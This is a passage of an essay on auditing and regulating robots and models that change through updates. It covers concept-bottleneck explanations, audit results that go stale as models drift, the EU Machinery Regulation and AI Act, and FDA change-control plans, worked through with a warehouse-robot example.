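Most of these gains are about the size of the standard errors, so it is safer to conclude that the readable interface did not reduce accuracy here. Fixing the concepts didn't reduce adaptability either. When Cho and colleagues rebuilt the tree for each new group instead, the heart-disease scores fell to 0.73 and 0.82. But every group had the same measurements and possible outcomes. Fixing the concepts would more likely reduce adaptability when new data require a concept that the tree lacks, but Cho and colleagues did not test that.

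### When the name stays and the test moves

The tree's rules never change, but the network makes the prediction. The network's most likely group matched the tree's in only 81% to 91% of cases. In the rest, the explanation gives a rule that the patient doesn't meet. Agreement also depended on how the network was updating. On the intensive-care data, it was 0.84 with the largest replay buffer and 0.77 without replay, with the same 16 or fewer names in both cases.

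The probabilities can also carry information that the names don't. If group A is the most likely concept for two patients, with a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other, $g$ can learn to treat that difference as a sign of risk. Researchers call this concept leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that it can occur even when the concepts are accurate. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that human corrections to the concepts can then make predictions worse, because the corrections remove the extra information.

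Cho and colleagues offer the option of passing on only the most likely group, which removes the graded values that carry this information. In their tests, performance changed little when they used the tree's groups instead of the network's, so leakage was probably small. But an update could increase it, so the comparison is worth repeating after each one.

A robot would be harder to equip this way, because nobody can write a threshold rule for "bowl grasped" in terms of pixels. A rule could use the gripper's sensors instead, for instance an opening of 2 to 4 cm and a force above 1 newton. But if the kitchen buys thicker bowls that hold the gripper open at 5 cm, the rule labels every successful grasp as a miss. A network trained on those labels learns the same mistake and still agrees perfectly with the rule. Only frames labelled by a person would reveal the error, so the operator needs a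 new hand-labelled sample after the surroundings change as well as after an update. The precision and recall test for named features would also work here.

### The price of freezing, and the case for updates

Singh and colleagues added capsules to a policy with and without LoRA fine-tuning to measure how much freezing the policy lowers its success rate. The simulated test used SpatialVLA, a vision-language-action model, and the real-arm test used Pi0.

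| Version | LIBERO-Long | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| Frozen, with capsules | 70.9 | 71.6 |
| Fine-tuned, with capsules | 74.3 | 75.1 |

Capsules helped more than fine-tuning did, but a fine-tuned policy with capsules beat a frozen policy with capsules by about 3.5 points. Freezing the weights therefore reduces performance only slightly, at least on tasks close to those the robot has already learned.

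The stronger argument for updating weights is that adding memories can't fix a flawed encoding. If the frozen sensor module produces the same code for a full bowl and an empty one, the robot will retrieve the same capsules for both, however many it has stored. CFAM also extends only existing skills, and Singh and colleagues leave entirely new ones out of scope. Weight updates can change the encoding itself, and even updating only the action expert helped the 16-robot fleet with its long tasks. None of these studies compares a growing memory with fleet training on the same tasks, so it is unknown how much freezing the weights limits a robot.

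Some designs freeze the policy only in part or only between releases. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) keeps the backbone frozen while the robot learns new skills with a small replay memory. It reports over 13% higher success than existing methods. An operator could also fine-tune and test a policy in the lab, freeze it for release, and let capsules handle small changes until the next release.

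The old capsules might not work with that next release, because each stores its action correction as a difference from the base policy's action. If the old policy stopped 2 cm short of the bowl and a capsule added the missing 2 cm, an updated policy that reaches the bowl by itself will overshoot by up to 2 cm. An update to the sensor module could also change the codes, so the robot retrieves the wrong capsules or none. The operator would have to retest the store with every new set of weights, and perhaps rebuild it.

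## Audits and laws for machines that change

Operators don't have to retest a robot after every update unless a customer or a law requires it. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2022) made an early case for such checks at a robotics conference in November 2021. Auditors would look for ways a learning robot can fail and check that it behaves as its designers intend when it works on its own. Bharadhwaj expected robots to depart from human preferences in increasingly subtle ways, so counting accidents would not be enough. The paper gave high-level guidance and explicitly left other researchers to develop a concrete framework.

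Researchers have since built parts of such an audit, including failure monitors, matched recordings for comparing checkpoints, and features whose names have been tested. None of the robot studies discussed here combines these parts into an audit repeated at every update. Work on language models has tested more directly how long an audit result should count.

### When an audit result expires

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same fairness audit three times over 13 months. Language models from five companies acted as investors. Each read a start-up's pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within a run, only the founder's name, gender and university varied. One run of one model on one pitch took 5,400 calls (216 founder profiles, 25 times each), and the whole study took 248,400.

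Founders from elite universities received more money in every run. The first audit, in September 2025, covered four models. A year later, two had been retired and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. The fourth, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name, but its bias toward elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size.

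Facchini distinguishes two ways such a result goes out of date. In version drift, the name still refers to the same model, but the provider changes how it runs, for example its safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. Google made such a replacement in October 2026, when it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

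The evidence for version drift comes from a single model. The prompts were identical byte for byte, so they can't explain the change. But Facchini's software didn't record which model answered in the first audit, and the study presents version drift as an interpretation of the change, not a proven cause. For three of the four replaced models, the comparison also can't separate the effect of the new model from other effects of the year that had passed. The study is good evidence that a year-old audit figure can be wrong, but weaker evidence of the cause.

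New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year. Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring a model, and failed to give the promised notice in both cases the study could check. The paper proposes that any change to a model should trigger a new audit, that providers should be required to announce such changes, and that every response should identify the model version that produced it. It also recommends auditing whole classes of models, because a bias they share can outlast any one of them.

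### Version records for a robot

Facchini leaves out models whose weights the user holds and runs. A warehouse that rents robots from a company that sends the updates is in much the same position as the investor in the study. A company that trains its own fleet controls the changes, so it can know about each one, but its audits still go out of date.

The proposal to audit after every change works badly when the weights change without a formal release. On the full schedule of the 96-robot fleet, one day's versions would need 40 to 60 hours of tests on two robots. The operator would have to batch the changes, or the rule would have to specify which changes are large enough to require an audit.

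Version records carry over more easily. The 96-robot system already tags each reply with a policy version. But a robot's behaviour can also change through its memory, as in CFAM, or through the statistics that scale its actions. A complete record would therefore include a fingerprint (a short code computed from a file's contents) of the weights, the memory and the scaling statistics.

A fingerprint can show that the version in an accident differs from the one in the audit, but an inspector needs the weights of both versions to find out how they differ. Pi0's weights take up about 6.6 GB at two bytes per weight, so five years of weekly releases would need about 1.7 TB, which fits on one ordinary disk.

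### What the Machinery Regulation covers

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), contains rules for machines that learn. It will apply from 20 January 2027. The EU amended it in July 2026 but kept that date. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an August note from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives the same date.

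The regulation covers most machines with powered moving parts. It exempts machines specially built for the military or police, research machines for temporary use in laboratories, and many household appliances. A bomb-disposal robot designed for the police would therefore be exempt, and some home robots may be too.

For most machines, the manufacturer assesses its own compliance. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. Two of these are safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machinery with such systems built in. For the machinery, the outside assessment covers only those systems.

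Both categories cover only safety functions, which protect people from a risk. A camera system that stops an arm when someone comes close has a safety function, but a policy that decides how to grasp a box normally doesn't, even though it moves the arm. The manufacturer of an ordinary device for detecting people can assess it alone if the device follows official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. If the device has self-evolving behaviour, the manufacturer needs a notified body.

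The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The term clearly covers a detector that retrains itself in the warehouse, but it may not cover one that the manufacturer retrains centrally and sends out frozen every week. An operator who adopts these batch releases to make inspection easier might therefore also argue that outside assessment is no longer compulsory.

### Limits on learning, and what the machine must log

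The Machinery Regulation restricts how learning may change a machine. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during the learning phase. A self-evolving machine designed to work with some autonomy must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The risk assessment must cover hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour that the manufacturer can foresee at the time of sale.

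A machine must log each version of safety software uploaded after sale and keep that record for five years from the upload. A self-evolving machine must also record data on how its software-based safety systems reached their decisions, and keep those data for a year. Both logs serve only to prove compliance when an authority asks for them. The five-year duty appears to cover a record of the versions, and the text doesn't clearly require copies of the weights.

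The regulation also deals with changes after sale. A substantial modification makes whoever carries it out legally the manufacturer, with a duty to assess the machine again (non-professional users who modify their own machines are exempt). But a change counts as substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
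- It makes new guards or protective devices necessary that require a change to the safety control system, or it requires further measures for stability or mechanical strength.

A planned weekly update therefore isn't a substantial modification, however much it changes the policy's representations. An unplanned update that makes the robot drop more boxes might not be one either, if the existing guards are enough.

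### The AI Act and the 2026 amendment

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence from 2024, addresses continual learning more directly. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A robot that trains only on its own successes could create such a loop by strengthening a shortcut.

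Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines more broadly than machinery law does. An unplanned change counts if it affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes don't count if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The scope of this exemption depends largely on how specific the description has to be. An assessor could learn almost nothing about the hundredth version of a policy from a description that said only "The policy will improve with experience."

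The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the AI Act applies to robots. It postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as biometric systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also exempted machinery from most of the Act's direct duties, to avoid two overlapping sets of rules. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation's safety annex, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

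The omnibus lists the AI Act provisions that the new requirements must reflect. The list includes Article 15, so some version of the feedback-loop rule should apply to machinery that learns. It also includes the provisions on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, but not Article 43. The Commission's new power covers only the safety annex. The definition of substantial modification is in the main text, so the narrower machinery definition will stay unless lawmakers change it.

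For about 18 months from January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will apply to learning machinery without these additions. Official standards for AI under that regulation were not yet available in August 2026, according to EUROGIP. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but those are also late, which was one reason for the postponement.

### A plan of changes approved in advance

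US medical-device law offers a more detailed way to handle expected changes. Since December 2022, it has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The agency's guidance for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method and the results a new version must achieve
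- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how they might affect one another

The manufacturer needs no new application to release a version that stays within the plan and passes its tests. A version that fails the tests can't be released under the plan, and a significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application. The AI Act similarly exempts changes determined in advance, but the FDA's guidance is more specific about what the manufacturer must commit to.

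A plan for a robot could require 120 ordinary trials and several hundred with moved cameras, changed lighting and reworded instructions, all on robots that supply no training data. If the plan allows each version to be half a percentage point worse than the one before, success could fall by 26 points over 52 weekly updates, so the plan should also set a fixed minimum success rate. Small allowances are also hard to enforce, because at a true success rate of 95%, chance alone moves the result of 120 trials by about two points in either direction.

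### One warehouse robot, updated every Monday

Suppose a manufacturer sells a wheeled robot with an arm that moves boxes in European warehouses. Every Monday, each robot receives a new picking policy, trained on the fleet's attempts from the previous week. A separate camera system detects people and slows the arm, and the manufacturer retrains that weekly too. A simple controller with fixed code caps the arm's speed and force.

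| Regime | New picking policy | Retrained person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | The manufacturer's own assessment, which covers the intended evolution; the robot stays within its task and movement space | Outside assessment if it counts as self-evolving; a five-year log of versions; decision data for one year |
| AI Act requirements, to reach machinery by 2 August 2028 | Probably none, because the policy has no safety function | Rules on risk management, data, accuracy and feedback loops; monitoring after sale; reports of serious incidents |
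| US change plan, if the robot were a medical device | Release without a new application if the version fits the plan and passes its tests | The same |

In the EU's usual form of type-examination, a notified body approves a particular design, and changes that may affect compliance need further approval, which would be hard to arrange for weekly updates to the detector. The Machinery Regulation also allows full quality assurance, in which the notified body approves and supervises the manufacturer's own procedures for design and testing. This suits weekly updates better, but the notified body may never examine a particular version.

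The picking policy affects what the robot does more than any other part, yet the law imposes the lightest duties on it. The five-year log covers safety software and the one-year data cover safety systems, so a manufacturer could argue that neither requirement applies to the policy. The robot must still collect evidence of any modification to its installed software. After an accident, an investigator could learn when the policy changed but have no copy of the old weights to compare with the new ones.

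The warehouse can also take on the manufacturer's duties. This happens if its engineers retrain the policy on their own recordings in a way the manufacturer never planned, and the retrained robot needs new guards that require changes to the safety controls.

### Duties about behaviour, records and representations

None of these regimes requires anyone to examine a network's representations. The table sorts the duties that come closest, together with some typical ones.

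| Duty | Source | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the defined task and movement space | Machinery Regulation | Behaviour |
| Pass the agreed tests before release | US change plan | Behaviour |
| Log versions of safety software | Machinery Regulation | Records |
| Keep data on safety decisions | Machinery Regulation | Records |
| Provide source code or programming logic on request | Machinery Regulation | Software design |
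| Communicate planned actions and the reasons for them | Machinery Regulation | Messages to operators |
| Give an assessor access to the trained model as a last resort | AI Act | Access to the network |

The duty to provide source code is of limited use for a neural network. The Machinery Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that people can understand. This definition covers the program that runs the network but hardly covers its billions of weights. An authority might argue that the weights are part of the "programming logic", which the regulation does not define.

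Where relevant, manufacturers must also adapt self-evolving machines to communicate to operators what they are going to do and why. A message such as "slowing down because a person is near" would probably satisfy this duty. The wording does not require the manufacturer to show that the stated reason caused the movement. MIND's notes usually named the wrong category of failure, which is a reason to be cautious about such explanations.

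The AI Act comes closest to inspection of the network. Under its Annex VII, a notified body can get access to a trained model and its parameters when all other reasonable ways of checking compliance have proved insufficient. The clause doesn't specify what the assessor should look for. The new machinery requirements also don't have to reflect it, so the warehouse robot may never be subject to it.

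### Tests and fixed limits, and the reply

There is a good case for leaving representations out of the law. A robot injures people through its movements, and inspectors can measure speed, force and success without agreeing on what a feature means. Tools for interpreting representations are also unreliable as legal evidence, as the errors of old probes and early crosscoders showed, so a dangerous robot could pass a check based on them and a safe one could fail.

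Tests of independent limits also stay valid after updates, which fits Facchini's argument that evidence lasts when auditors tie it to the level where a property belongs. The warehouse robot's maximum speed depends on the fixed controller, so a test of that controller still holds after every Monday's update. An update can, however, invalidate evidence about how the policy recognises a box.

Tests of behaviour are weaker for rare events. If a version makes no dangerous movement in $n$ independent trials, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. After 120 trials, that limit is 2.5%. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials, which 20 robots could finish in 25 hours at one minute each. But at that rate, 100 robots each making 1,000 picks a day could still make ten dangerous movements a day. Showing a rate below one in a million would take the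 same 20 robots about 104 days, and by then about 15 newer versions would have followed the one being tested.

Fixed limits reduce the harm from those rare movements, but a robot can stay within them while doing the wrong task. An arm can put a heavy box on the edge of a high shelf without exceeding any limit on speed or force, and the box may fall an hour later. Similarly, if the person detector has learned to recognise workers by their yellow vests, it may pass every test in which people wear them and miss a visitor in a dark coat. Trial results also hold only for the conditions sampled, as Pi0's failures under moved cameras showed.

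Checking the detector's internal representations on stored frames could help the manufacturer choose test conditions for each version. If the detector responds more strongly to vests after an update, the next step is to test it on people who aren't wearing vests. Whether a version passes would still depend on how the detector behaves in the tests, so an error in the internal check would lead to some extra trials but would not by itself get a dangerous version approved.

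It would be premature to require manufacturers to certify what a policy's representations mean, since nobody has shown that the interpretation tools keep working through a long series of robot updates. A requirement to keep each released version in runnable form, with its memory, scaling statistics and a set of matched recordings, is easier to defend because it costs little for weekly releases and would let investigators apply better tools later. The Commission can already add new categories of machinery to the list for compulsory outside assessment, and one permitted ground for doing so is uncertainty in the methods for assessing a new technology's risks. It would first have to find that learning policies present a serious potential risk, and accident data from working fleets would be the most direct evidence of such a risk.
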